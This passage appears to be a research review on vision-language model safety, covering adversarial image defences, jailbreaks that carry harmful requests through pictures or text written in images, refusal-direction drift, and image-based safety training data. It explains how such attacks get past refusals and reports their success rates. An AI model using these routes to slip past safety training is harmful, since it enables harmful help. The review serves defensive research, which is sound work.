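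More adversarial training usually made hallucination worse. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, F1 fell from 84.5% with the original CLIP to 80.8% with FARE at 2/255 and 76.3% at 4/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues' scores also fell as they made instruction tuning more adversarial. The exception is Malik and colleagues' AdvXLCLIP-L model, whose F1 rose by 1.4 points after adversarial instruction tuning. In theory, adversarial training could reduce both hallucination and vulnerability to adversarial images, because an encoder that ignores tiny pixel patterns might rely more on the shapes of objects and so give the backbone better evidence. These results suggest that this is not usually the main effect.

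Lost accuracy on clean images explains some of the pattern, but not all of it, because a model that recognizes images less accurately will make more mistakes about objects. Wang, Xie and colleagues' most heavily trained model and FARE had similar clean accuracy on VQAv2, at 69.4% and 67.8%, but their POPE scores were 83.0% and 77.8%. In Malik and colleagues' table, the last model is less than a point ahead of FARE on questions about clean images but almost 8 points ahead on POPE.

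The researchers used more varied data for the better models and trained those models' projectors and backbones to work with the new encoder. FARE is meant to go into a finished model, whose backbone may rely more on its language prior when the encoder's vectors are slightly unfamiliar. No study tested these factors separately. F1 also drops when a model answers "no" too often, so the scores alone can't show how many extra objects a model invented. The most plausible reading is that adversarial training makes hallucination somewhat worse and training on large, varied data undoes most of that effect.

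### Noise, filters and detectors

Developers can also leave the encoder unchanged and alter each image before the model receives it. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images for ordinary LLaVA and raised its scores under attack from near zero to roughly the level of robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise seems to disrupt the attacker's perturbation. It raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, compared with about 0.95 for their robust model without noise. The defence still helped when the attacker optimised the perturbation across many noisy copies of the image, but Malik and colleagues say it does not hold against an attacker who can adapt fully to it. Adding a warning about altered images to the prompt hardly helped.

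Randomised smoothing adds noise many times, runs the model on every copy and takes the most common answer. It comes with a proof, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the winning answer with probability p above one half, then no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here means ℓ2 distance, as in Carlini and colleagues' tests, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

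With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32. Changing all 338,688 values in a LLaVA-1.5 image by 4/255 gives a length of 9.1. The guarantee would therefore cover a change of only about 0.14/255 to every value, which is less than one pixel step (1/255). Covering 4/255 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 7, which would make the picture unrecognizable. Smoothing also needs many runs per question. Voting makes little sense for free-form descriptions, because each run may word its answer differently.

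Detection and purification also require extra computation for every image. The detector JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input and compares the model's answers to them. DiffPure, which Qi and colleagues had tried, runs each picture through an image-generating model. A robust encoder, once trained, adds no computation when the model answers.

Hossain and Imteaj compared these defences on 100 prompts, using adversarial images with a very large perturbation budget of 128/255. The share of toxic answers from the Vicuna-based LLaVA fell from 65% to 50% with JailGuard, 47% with FARE, and 42% with either Sim-CLIP+ or the stronger setting of DiffPure. Again, they had not optimised the images against any of the defences.

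*ORCA* (2025), another defence for models that are already trained, shows why such tests need a baseline without an attack. On attacked images, it raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on POPE's popular questions from 50.0% to 87.7%. But mPLUG-Owl had scored only 50.6% on Li and colleagues' original test, without an attack. The defence changed the accuracy of Qwen-VL-Chat, a stronger model, by between −2.7 and +3.0 points.

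### Attacks that need no hidden perturbation

Of these defences, only smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. The evidence for robust encoders is that attacks on them failed, but nearly all of those attacks were limited to small pixel changes and tested on models with CLIP-style encoders. Developers also can't swap in a robust encoder when a model has no vision encoder, as with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

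An attacker can also make the harmful content visible in the picture, and an encoder that reads the picture accurately then passes the harmful request on to the backbone. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their most robust models at 16/255, parts of the target sentence began to appear as visible marks in the picture. An attack called HADES combines written text and harmful imagery with a perturbation. Against the two LLaVA models that Hossain and Imteaj tested, it succeeded 82% to 96% of the time with the original encoder and 64% to 74% of the time with Sim-CLIP+.

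## Harmful requests conveyed by the picture: why text refusals miss them

An attacker can get around a model's refusals with an unaltered image. Suppose a bakery trains its assistant to keep its apple cake recipe secret. The assistant declines when a customer asks for the recipe by name, but it may give the recipe away when the customer uploads a photograph of the cake and asks how to make "this". The photograph supplies the part of the request that would have triggered a refusal if written in words. Vision-language models make the same mistake with dangerous requests.

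### The first large measurement

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, measured the problem with 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, from fraud to financial advice. Each question comes with three images, which makes 5,040 image-text pairs. The image conveys the key part of the question through an illustration, written words or both, and the accompanying text no longer names it. These are some of the attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

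| Scenario | Text only | Illustration | Written words in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 22.7% | 79.4% |
| Fraud | 9.2% | 20.1% | 72.7% |
| Malware | 26.3% | 20.5% | 65.9% |
| Economic harm | 3.0% | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| Political lobbying | 84.3% | 73.9% | 94.8% |
| Financial advice | 92.2% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Average of all 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% |

The overall average combines two very different groups of scenarios. In the five about politics and professional advice, text alone already succeeded 88% of the time, so images could add little. Success in these scenarios is milder, such as expressing a political opinion or giving financial advice without a disclaimer. In the other eight, the average success rate rose from 11% with text alone to 16% with illustrations and 55% with images of written words. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which proposes a defence that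 turns images into text, tests only eight of the scenarios because text-only models do poorly on the rest.

Most of the increase therefore came from words that LLaVA read in the image. A model that reads such text poorly can look safe on this test. Liu and colleagues found that some of the 12 models they tested avoided harmful answers only because they misread the image or wrote something irrelevant.

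### Newer models and two kinds of comparison

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested six much newer models. They tried four ways of conveying a harmful request through images and compared each with a text version of the same idea. Three AI judges decided whether an answer gave usable help. These are the success rates, mostly for the best of five attempts, with the image version first and the text version second:

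| Model | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% / 10.7% | 4.1% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 8.1% | 13.8% / 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% / 5.7% | 11.5% / 16.9% | 14.4% / 16.9% | 13.2% / 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% / 89.3% | 52.0% / 58.8% | 32.8% / 58.8% | 52.2% / 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% / 15.1% | 45.6% / 19.0% | 48.6% / 19.0% | 6.3% / no result |
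| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% / 86.8% | 35.6% / 29.5% | 51.5% / 29.5% | 29.6% / 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% / 84.9% | 41.1% / 39.0% | 58.1% / 39.0% | 38.4% / 62.3% |

The study's abstract highlights the first result for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the image version succeeded almost four times as often as the text version. The percentages are consistent with a set of 159 requests, so the difference would be about 48 requests, which is unlikely to be chance. But in the same comparison, the gap was 8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and less than 3 for the other four models, and the text version succeeded very slightly more often on two of those four.

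Across the table, images did better in 11 cases and text in 12. These results show that the weakness to images depends heavily on the model and on how the image conveys the request, although Azulay and colleagues describe it as systematic. In the fourth comparison, text did better on every model that had results for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous images, which the models often misunderstood. If that is right, some of these attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

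The text versions in this study were attacks too, since they also disguised the request. A comparison with plain text gives a much clearer gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, took the 972 questions from MM-SafetyBench's eight clearly harmful scenarios and gave them to six models as ordinary text and as image-text pairs:

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image |
|---|---|---|
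| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

All of these models refuse harmful requests less often when an image conveys them than when they are stated plainly in text, but a good textual disguise can work just as well as an image.

### Refusal and drift in a two-dimensional example

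One explanation is that the backbone can still refuse, but an image changes its activations so that the refusal doesn't start. This explanation builds on the refusal direction that researchers had found in text-only chat models. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how images, audio and video affect this direction in three open models.

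They represented each request by h, the vector that the backbone computes at the last input token in a given layer. They then calculated a refusal direction, r, from harmful requests in text, and a drift, d, from harmful requests that they had in both text and non-text form:

r = average h(refused requests) − average h(answered requests)

d = average [ h(non-text version) − h(text version) ]

The drift may partly lie along the refusal direction. To study the rest separately, they subtracted that part, which leaves a drift direction g at right angles to r:

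g = d − (d · r ÷ |r|²) r

A made-up example with two coordinates shows what these quantities mean. Suppose the model refuses any request whose refusal coordinate is above 3:

| Request | Refusal coordinate | Drift coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, as text | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful, as text | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless, with an image | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful, with an image | 2 | 4 |

The model refuses the harmful request as text alone but answers it when it comes with an image. The image moves the request by (−3, 4), so d is (−3, 4) and g is (0, 4).

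With images, the refusal coordinates of the harmful and harmless requests are only 1 apart. If individual requests vary by 1 in either direction, harmful requests with images fall between 1 and 3 and harmless ones between 0 and 2, so no threshold separates them all. If the image had instead lowered both coordinates by 3, they would still be 4 apart, and a lower threshold would solve the problem.

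Guo and colleagues call this loss of separation safety geometry collapse. Their measure of it compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, using the silhouette coefficient:

(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

For each request, a is its average distance along the refusal direction from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the other group. When a is 1, the coefficient is 0.75 if b is 4 but only 0.2 if b is 1.25. In all three models, the coefficient fell and the attack success rate rose as the drift coordinate increased.

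This is a correlation. Each type of input tended to have its own range of drift, so comparing high drift with low drift partly means comparing images with audio, which may differ in other ways. Also, the measure shows how well the refusal direction predicts the model's behaviour, which isn't quite the same as showing whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Testing whether the refusal mechanism still works

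Zhang and colleagues measured the shift differently. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates harmless text from harmful text that the model refused. Then they moved the activations for 20 harmless requests along this direction and recorded how far each had to go before the model refused. They used the median distance as the refusal boundary and estimated it separately for text and images.

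For Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests were beyond the boundary, compared with 42.6% of harmful requests with images. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 31.9% and 0%. The position of each image request was measured relative to the average harmless request with an image, so a shift that affected all image inputs equally would cancel out. The harmful requests had moved closer to the harmless ones, or the boundary had moved further away.

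They also pushed harmless requests with images past the boundary, and the models refused 68% to 92% of them. Equally large pushes in the opposite direction produced refusals at most 8% of the time, and pushes at right angles at most 18%. I think Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the safety mechanism survives intact and that images merely bypass it. The experiment shows that forcing a model's activations into the right region can still produce a refusal, but this could happen even if the model could not detect that a picture was harmful.

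Guo and colleagues' intervention is better evidence on this point. They subtracted a multiple of the drift direction from the activations:

new h = h − λg

Since g is at right angles to r, the subtraction doesn't directly push the model towards refusing. Yet unsafe answers generally became less common as λ increased. In later layers, harmful requests moved towards refusal much more than harmless ones.

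The example can reproduce this if later layers compute the refusal coordinate as

1 + harm × (4 − 0.75 × drift)

where harm is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. With a drift of 4, the harmful request ends up at 2 and the model answers it. Reducing the drift to 2 raises it to 3.5, so the model refuses, while the harmless request stays at 1. The information about harm was present throughout, but drift reduced its effect.

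Evidence is mixed on whether unrelated images weaken refusals, as they should if images in general cause the drift. When Liu and colleagues paired harmful text with random photographs, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 was 5.1% for illegal activity, about the same as with no picture. But Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which adding a blank image was enough to weaken refusals. The drift may depend on where the harmful content appears as well as on the presence of an image.

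### Correcting activations while the model runs

When the same amount of drift is subtracted from every input, a large λ also removes information that the model needs to interpret the picture. Guo and colleagues' method, ReGap, adjusts the correction for each input. It first applies a small correction and measures how far the input moves towards refusal in a later layer. If the input moves further than a threshold, ReGap applies a stronger correction before the model starts its answer. Otherwise it applies a weak one or none.

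They compared it with ShiftDC, an earlier method that removes the part of the shift lying along the refusal direction. In the example, ShiftDC would correct the −3 and ReGap would reduce the 4. The table shows how often the models failed to refuse requests from MM-SafetyBench, and their accuracy on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | Not refused: no correction | ReGap | ShiftDC | Accuracy: no correction | ReGap | ShiftDC |
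|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 76.8% | 14.2% | 46.3% | 25.0% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 69.8% | 65.4% | 57.6% | 43.4% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 58.1% | 36.3% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 40.4% |

ReGap preserved accuracy on all three models, but its effect on safety varied widely. It hardly helped MiniCPM here, although it cut that model's rate from 86.4% to 30.6% on image inputs from Omni-SafetyBench, which also supplied ReGap's calibration data. The correction may not have transferred to a different set of images.

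ShiftDC prevented more unsafe answers on two of the three models, so the shift along the refusal direction evidently matters too. But it also did more damage to ordinary abilities. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on questions about sound fell from 66.0% to 3.2%. Adding the refusal direction to every input reduced unsafe answers further on average, but Guo and colleagues report a sharp loss of general ability and many refusals of harmless requests.

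ReGap's ability to identify harmful requests may be partly an artefact of its calibration. The harmful examples came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so the threshold could reflect differences between the collections. A better test would use pairs of examples that look alike and differ only in whether the request is acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues' MMAligner makes a lasting correction through training, using only 200 requests from MM-SafetyBench. If δ is a harmful request's distance past the refusal boundary, with negative values for requests that fall short, the penalty is

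ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + max(0, δ)²

with a weight on each term. If both weights are 1, a request 1 unit short of the boundary has a penalty of 1.31. At 0.5 beyond the boundary the penalty is 0.72, and at 2 beyond it is 4.13. Training therefore moves harmful requests slightly past the boundary but no further. Another penalty keeps harmless requests where they were.

After training, all four open models refused at least 99% of 772 other requests from MM-SafetyBench, up from between 25% and 61%. Scores on two tests of ordinary visual ability, MMBench and MMStar, fell by about 1% and 2%. LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4% of the requests before training but only 0.6% of much the same requests in the earlier comparison, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed.

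Neither group's usefulness tests focus on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to safely store a chemical shown in a photograph. A model could keep its scores on ordinary questions and still refuse many of these harmless requests.

### When visual training weakens refusals of text

The shift caused by images can't explain every failure, because some models also refuse fewer text-only requests after visual training. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-Chat on LLaVA's data after removing examples that automatic filters flagged as unsafe. Text-only attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time before the training and 54.4% afterwards.

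The model also refused fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, which contains safe questions that sound dangerous, its refusal rate fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. It performed about as well as before on other language tasks. Visual training seems to have weakened its general tendency to refuse, so it answered more harmless requests but also more harmful ones.

With images, attacks on the trained model succeeded 96.2% of the time. Lee and colleagues used different requests for the two tests, so the extra 42 points can't be attributed to the images. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model the same requests as text and as images. If visual training had weakened refusals equally for both, their models would have refused both at similar rates. Weakened refusals can therefore explain low refusal rates overall, but the gap between text and images needs another explanation.

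### Whether the model recognises the harm

A model may also answer because it doesn't recognise what the picture and the question mean together. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out. Two AI judges found that at least 97% of the harmful image-text pairs had the same intent as their text versions. When the four open models did not refuse a request with an image, 83% to 98% of their answers engaged at least partly with the harmful request.

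These checks show that the models usually understood the subject of the request, but not that they recognised it as harmful, since a model can follow an instruction without judging it. Most of LLaVA-NeXT's engagement was also partial, and only 25% of its answers fully addressed the request.

Other evidence suggests that models can detect harm in requests they still answer. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful questions, LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on a small version of MM-SafetyBench fell from 77% to 16%. The weights and pictures hadn't changed, so the model must already have been able to detect something wrong in many of the pictures, unless the instruction made it refuse more requests of every kind. In preliminary work on model activations, Azulay and colleagues found that their image attacks weakened the refusal signal while the harmful concept remained detectable.

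### Missing training examples

These models may also comply with such requests because nobody taught them to refuse. Some, like LLaVA-1.5, had no safety dataset in their visual training. When Lee and colleagues included image-based safety examples in the same visual training, attacks with images almost stopped working, but text attacks still succeeded much more often than before visual training. The failures to refuse image attacks and text attacks therefore seem to have at least partly separate causes.

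A lack of training examples and a shift in activations are compatible explanations for why a model refuses a request in text but accepts its equivalent in a picture. The shift describes what goes wrong inside the model, and the lack of examples explains why training didn't correct it. Guo and colleagues argue that the lack of examples can't fully explain the behavior. The drift experiments also show that the model already has some of the ability to refuse, so developers may need fewer examples than they would to teach it from nothing.

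Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this in a version where they froze the backbone and trained only its connection to the vision encoder. With the same 200 requests, average refusals on MM-SafetyBench rose from 38% to 71%. The backbone could evidently refuse many more of these requests if the image vectors reached it in a different form. However, MMBench scores fell by about 10%, and although LLaVA-1.5 refused more than twice as often, a separate safety classifier judged its answers no less harmful than before. The new connection may also have learned to trigger refusals without conveying the picture any better.

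### Separating the explanations

In a cleaner experiment, researchers would build two VLMs from the same safety-trained backbone and visual data, freezing the backbone in one and tuning it in the other. They would then give both models the same harmful requests as text and with images. The frozen model would treat text exactly as the original did, because the weights that process text wouldn't have changed.

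Suppose the original model refuses 90% of the text requests. The frozen model would also refuse 90% as text, but might refuse only 50% with images. The tuned model might refuse 60% as text and 30% with images. Visual tuning would then have lowered text refusals by 30 points, and images would have lowered refusals by 40 points even with the backbone unchanged. If the frozen model instead refused 90% in both forms, the main problem would be that tuning weakens refusals.

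Researchers could test whether the frozen model had recognised the request by asking it to restate the whole request in words, then submitting that restatement as text. If the model left out the harmful part, it would have misunderstood the picture. If it had answered the request with the image but restated it correctly and refused it as text, it would have understood the content, and the problem would be how the image affected refusal. Researchers could then add a few image-based refusals from one scenario and repeat the test on the other 12 to see how much of the remaining gap came from missing examples.

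## Safety training data with images

Vision-language models may answer harmful requests partly because their training data lacks examples of refusing requests that include images. If so, developers can add such examples. These take more work to produce than text-only refusals, which are already plentiful, because each one needs a suitable picture. Training on them also takes longer. Researchers disagree about whether safety data needs to contain images at all.

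### Two thousand pictures

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) argues for including images in safety training data and introduces a dataset called VLGuard. It has 2,000 training images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, one acceptable and one not, and each harmful image comes with one, for a total of 3,023 pairs. GPT-4V wrote the instructions and the answers. Because the same harmless photograph appears with both a helpful answer and a refusal, the photograph alone doesn't determine whether the model should answer or refuse.

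They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard and 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary training examples, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. For comparison, they replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset and kept the same 5,000 examples. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model answered harmful requests:

| Harmful request | Before | After VLGuard | After text-only safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
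| Harmful instruction with a harmless image | 87.5% | 0.9% | 85.1% |
| Harmful image | 72.6% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Request written inside an image (FigStep) | 90.4% | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| Text only, with a phrase that pushes the model to comply | 78.3% | 13.1% | 8.9% |

The text-only data protected LLaVA against text attacks slightly better than VLGuard did, but it barely helped with images. The first row is the most surprising because its instructions are harmful as written.

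Training on VLGuard left LLaVA about as useful as before and didn't simply make it refuse more often. When GPT-4V compared answers to acceptable questions about harmless images, it rated LLaVA's better than its own in 18.8% of cases before the training and 19.0% afterwards. LLaVA answered 80.8% of XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding questions, down from 91.2%. But Vicuna, its original backbone, answered only 74.0% of them and complied with more of XSTest's unsafe requests (9.5%, compared with 6.0% for the retrained LLaVA).

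The near-zero rates probably overstate how well the method works. Zong and colleagues took their test images from the same collections as the training images, so the two sets looked alike. FigStep contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't test whether the model would also refuse a shopping list typed in the same style. However, a model trained on 500 of the images with the privacy examples removed still refused every harmful image in the privacy category, so it had learned more than to refuse the topics in its training data.

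### A hundred thousand preferences

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a much larger dataset of 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. They searched a web collection for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini wrote a simple question about each picture and then turned it into a harder question and a statement. Twelve models supplied the answers, and GPT-4V chose the better of two based on harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

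People agreed with GPT-4V's choice in 94% to 98% of the pairs of answers they checked. But an automatic classifier flagged 11.7% of the preferred answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on samples of different sizes, using both DPO and reinforcement learning. The results with DPO were:

| Training examples | MM-SafetyBench, attack success | Text attacks with an added phrase | HarmEval, unsafe answers | HelpEval, preferred to GPT-4V |
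|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9% | 99.6% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| 1,000 | 18.8% | 96.7% | 26.0% | 35.7% |
| 5,000 | 4.5% | 40.0% | 1.9% | 42.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 40.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.7% |
| 90,000 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 50.6% |

HarmEval and HelpEval are the dataset's own tests, with 265 questions each. Most of the safety gain came between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and there was none after 30,000. The slight rise on MM-SafetyBench at the end is about six answers out of 672, so it is probably noise. Helpfulness kept improving, which is a better reason than safety to collect the remaining 60,000 examples.

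The variety of answers mattered as well as the number. With about 10,000 examples, text attacks with the added phrase succeeded 65.4% of the time when the answers came from only the three safest models, 60.8% when they came from only the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all twelve. A model apparently needs both good and bad answers in its training data to learn the difference between them.

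Image data can also train the projector, which text never passes through. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench was 0.6% when the researchers trained the projector along with the backbone, and 1.6% when they trained the backbone alone. This fits their suggestion that the projector learns to convey harmful content better, but the difference is only about seven answers.

### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that every input to a VLM eventually passes through the backbone, so a backbone that has lost the tendency to write harmful text should be safe whatever form the request takes. They used unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers as well as raising that of refusals. Their total loss is

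−0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + KL(original model, new model)

where L is −log p for the given text. The last term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary questions have moved from those of the original. If the probability of a harmful answer falls from 10% to 1%, L(harmful answer) rises from 2.3 to 4.6, and the total loss falls by about 1.15.

They ran this on text-only data and compared it with three kinds of training on images. These are the attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard:

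| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning, varied images (JailBreakV) | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning worked best and took less than a sixth of the time. But the only image data used for unlearning was FigStep, a small set containing only pictures of written text. Ordinary fine-tuning on more varied images nearly matched text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage explains the weak result for image-based unlearning. Their experiment therefore shows that broad text data works better than narrow image data, but it doesn't show that images add nothing.

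The method may also be fragile. L(harmful answer) has no upper limit, so training can keep reducing the total loss by making harmful text less likely, and only the other two terms protect normal language. Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary visual questions held steady at about 68%. But when Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on the same model for *VLSBench*, the model began to repeat itself and scored zero on two tests of general ability, MME and MM-Vet. A variant called SafeUnlearning avoided this collapse.

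### Tests that repeat the harm in words

Hu and colleagues think text-only training looks sufficient because the usual tests give the harm away in the question. If a picture shows a gambling site and the question also mentions gambling, the model can refuse without looking at the picture. They call this visual leakage. To measure it, they asked a version of Llama Guard that accepts images to judge each image-text pair, then the text alone:

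| Test | Pairs judged unsafe | Also unsafe as text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| JailBreakV, plain requests | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench, image version | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% |

The judge in this check flagged only 30.9% of the HarmBench pairs, although the test consists of harmful requests. If it missed pairs in which only the picture showed the harm, the check left out evidence against leakage. Still, the questions quoted in the study repeat what their pictures show.

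VLSBench, the replacement test, has 2,241 pairs. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions until the wording was harmless, and the researchers paired them with pictures that supply the missing context. A response counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning. Here are the safety rates after fine-tuning on text-only data or on VLGuard:

| Model | Test | Before | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
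| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SafeBench | 50.6% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSBench | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | SafeBench | 64.6% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSBench | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SafeBench | 87.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VLSBench | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Text-only and image data work almost equally well when the question reveals the harm (leakage), but image data does better on all three models when it doesn't. This supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion that image data is preferable without leakage. But text-only training produced half of the improvement for the smaller LLaVA and 83% of it for Qwen2-VL. A stronger model may be better at applying refusals learned from text to images. It may also have learned to add warnings to everything, and VLSBench results can't rule this out because the benchmark's designers removed the harmless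 pairs.

The leak may also explain an apparent contradiction with VLGuard's results. SafeBench and FigStep come from the same research project, but text-only training made LLaVA safe on 96.4% of SafeBench while leaving it answering 87.0% of FigStep. In the SafeBench example that Hu and colleagues show, the text repeats the words in the picture, whereas FigStep puts the request in the picture. The two groups also used different training data and scoring, so the leak may be only part of the reason.

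Leakage explains less of the unlearning result on Jailbreak in Pieces. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) describes that attack as a generic prompt combined with an optimised image, so refusing based on the wording alone should not be enough to stop it.

VLSBench also shows that some image data teaches models little about safety. After DPO on 30,000 SPA-VL examples, LLaVA gave safe responses to only 27.0% of VLSBench, although training on that many examples had made it almost perfect on MM-SafetyBench. Reinforcement learning on the same data reached 35.5%. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt, which had also helped LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench, worked better than either method. It raised the rate of safe responses to 44.5% for LLaVA without the SPA-VL training, measured on a sample of 500 cases.

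Part of the failure occurs even without an image. Hu and colleagues gave two text-only language models a written description of the picture along with the question. On a sample of 200 cases, Qwen2.5 responded safely 22.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 33.5%. Neither model had to interpret an image, but both still usually failed to connect the scene with the request. Text examples that describe a scene might teach some of this connection with little effort, though they wouldn't help a model that misreads the picture.

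### A harmless question about a harmless picture

The hardest examples to write combine harmless text with a harmless image. The SIUO test ("safe inputs, unsafe output") consists of such cases. In one that Lee and colleagues quote, a person who is extremely cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the image shows a fire. A good answer warns against touching the flames and suggests a safer way to warm up.

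Neither the question nor the picture determines the right response on its own:

| Question | Photo of a campfire | Photo of a basin of warm water |
|---|---|---|
| "Where can I put my hands to warm them?" | Warn | Answer |
| "Was this taken indoors?" | Answer | Answer |

A model that uses only the question or only the picture can get at most three of these four cases right. Text-only data can't show a model the difference between the two photographs, so images are most clearly needed here. The data also has to include the same question with different pictures. If every question about cold hands came with a picture of a campfire, the model could learn to warn whenever someone mentioned cold hands.

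In a pilot test for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that an open model from the Qwen3-VL series responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text but only 53.3% when it was in the picture. They then read 200 failed answers, half from VLSBench and half from SIUO. In 37% of them, the model didn't mention the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it discussed that part but didn't treat it as dangerous, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving advice on changing its parts.

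The two kinds of failure need different data. A model that fails to detect hazardous objects might improve with more examples of them, while a model that recognises a fire needs examples of what can go wrong when someone acts on its answer. The percentages are approximate because a model can detect something without including it in its answer.

Lee and colleagues show that a small dataset can greatly raise a model's score on SIUO. They had a larger VLM write two questions for each of 700 everyday photographs, one harmless and one that becomes harmful when combined with the picture. Fine-tuning on these 1,400 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of safe answers from 26.3% to 69.5%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 13.2% to 73.7%. Pragma-VL, a much more resource-intensive method that uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, reached 61.1% for Qwen and 68.9% for LLaVA. The percentages are consistent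 with 167 test cases, so the advantage over Pragma-VL is about 14 cases for Qwen and eight for LLaVA. Lee and colleagues argue that a benchmark score can't show how deeply a model has learned to be safe, and they don't claim that their training is better.

The dataset varies the question and keeps the picture the same, so the wording may be enough to identify which questions call for a refusal. A stricter dataset would also pair each question with a second picture that makes the question harmless.

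### Covering the combinations

HoliSafe is a dataset that labels the image, the text and their combined meaning separately. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) lists its five categories. With the campfire, they might look like this:

| Image | Text | Together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | A campfire, and a question about toasting bread |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | A campfire, and a question about where to put cold hands |
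| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A campfire, and a question about burning down a neighbour's shed |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | A person holding a hand in the flames, and "How do I do this?" |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The same picture, and a question about pressuring a friend to copy it |

Three labels with two values each allow eight combinations. In the three missing combinations, the image, the text or both are unsafe, but the request as a whole is acceptable. For example, a user might upload the picture of the hand in the flames and ask what first aid the person needs. A model trained only on the five categories would have no examples of an alarming picture paired with a helpful answer, and it could learn to refuse whenever a picture is alarming.

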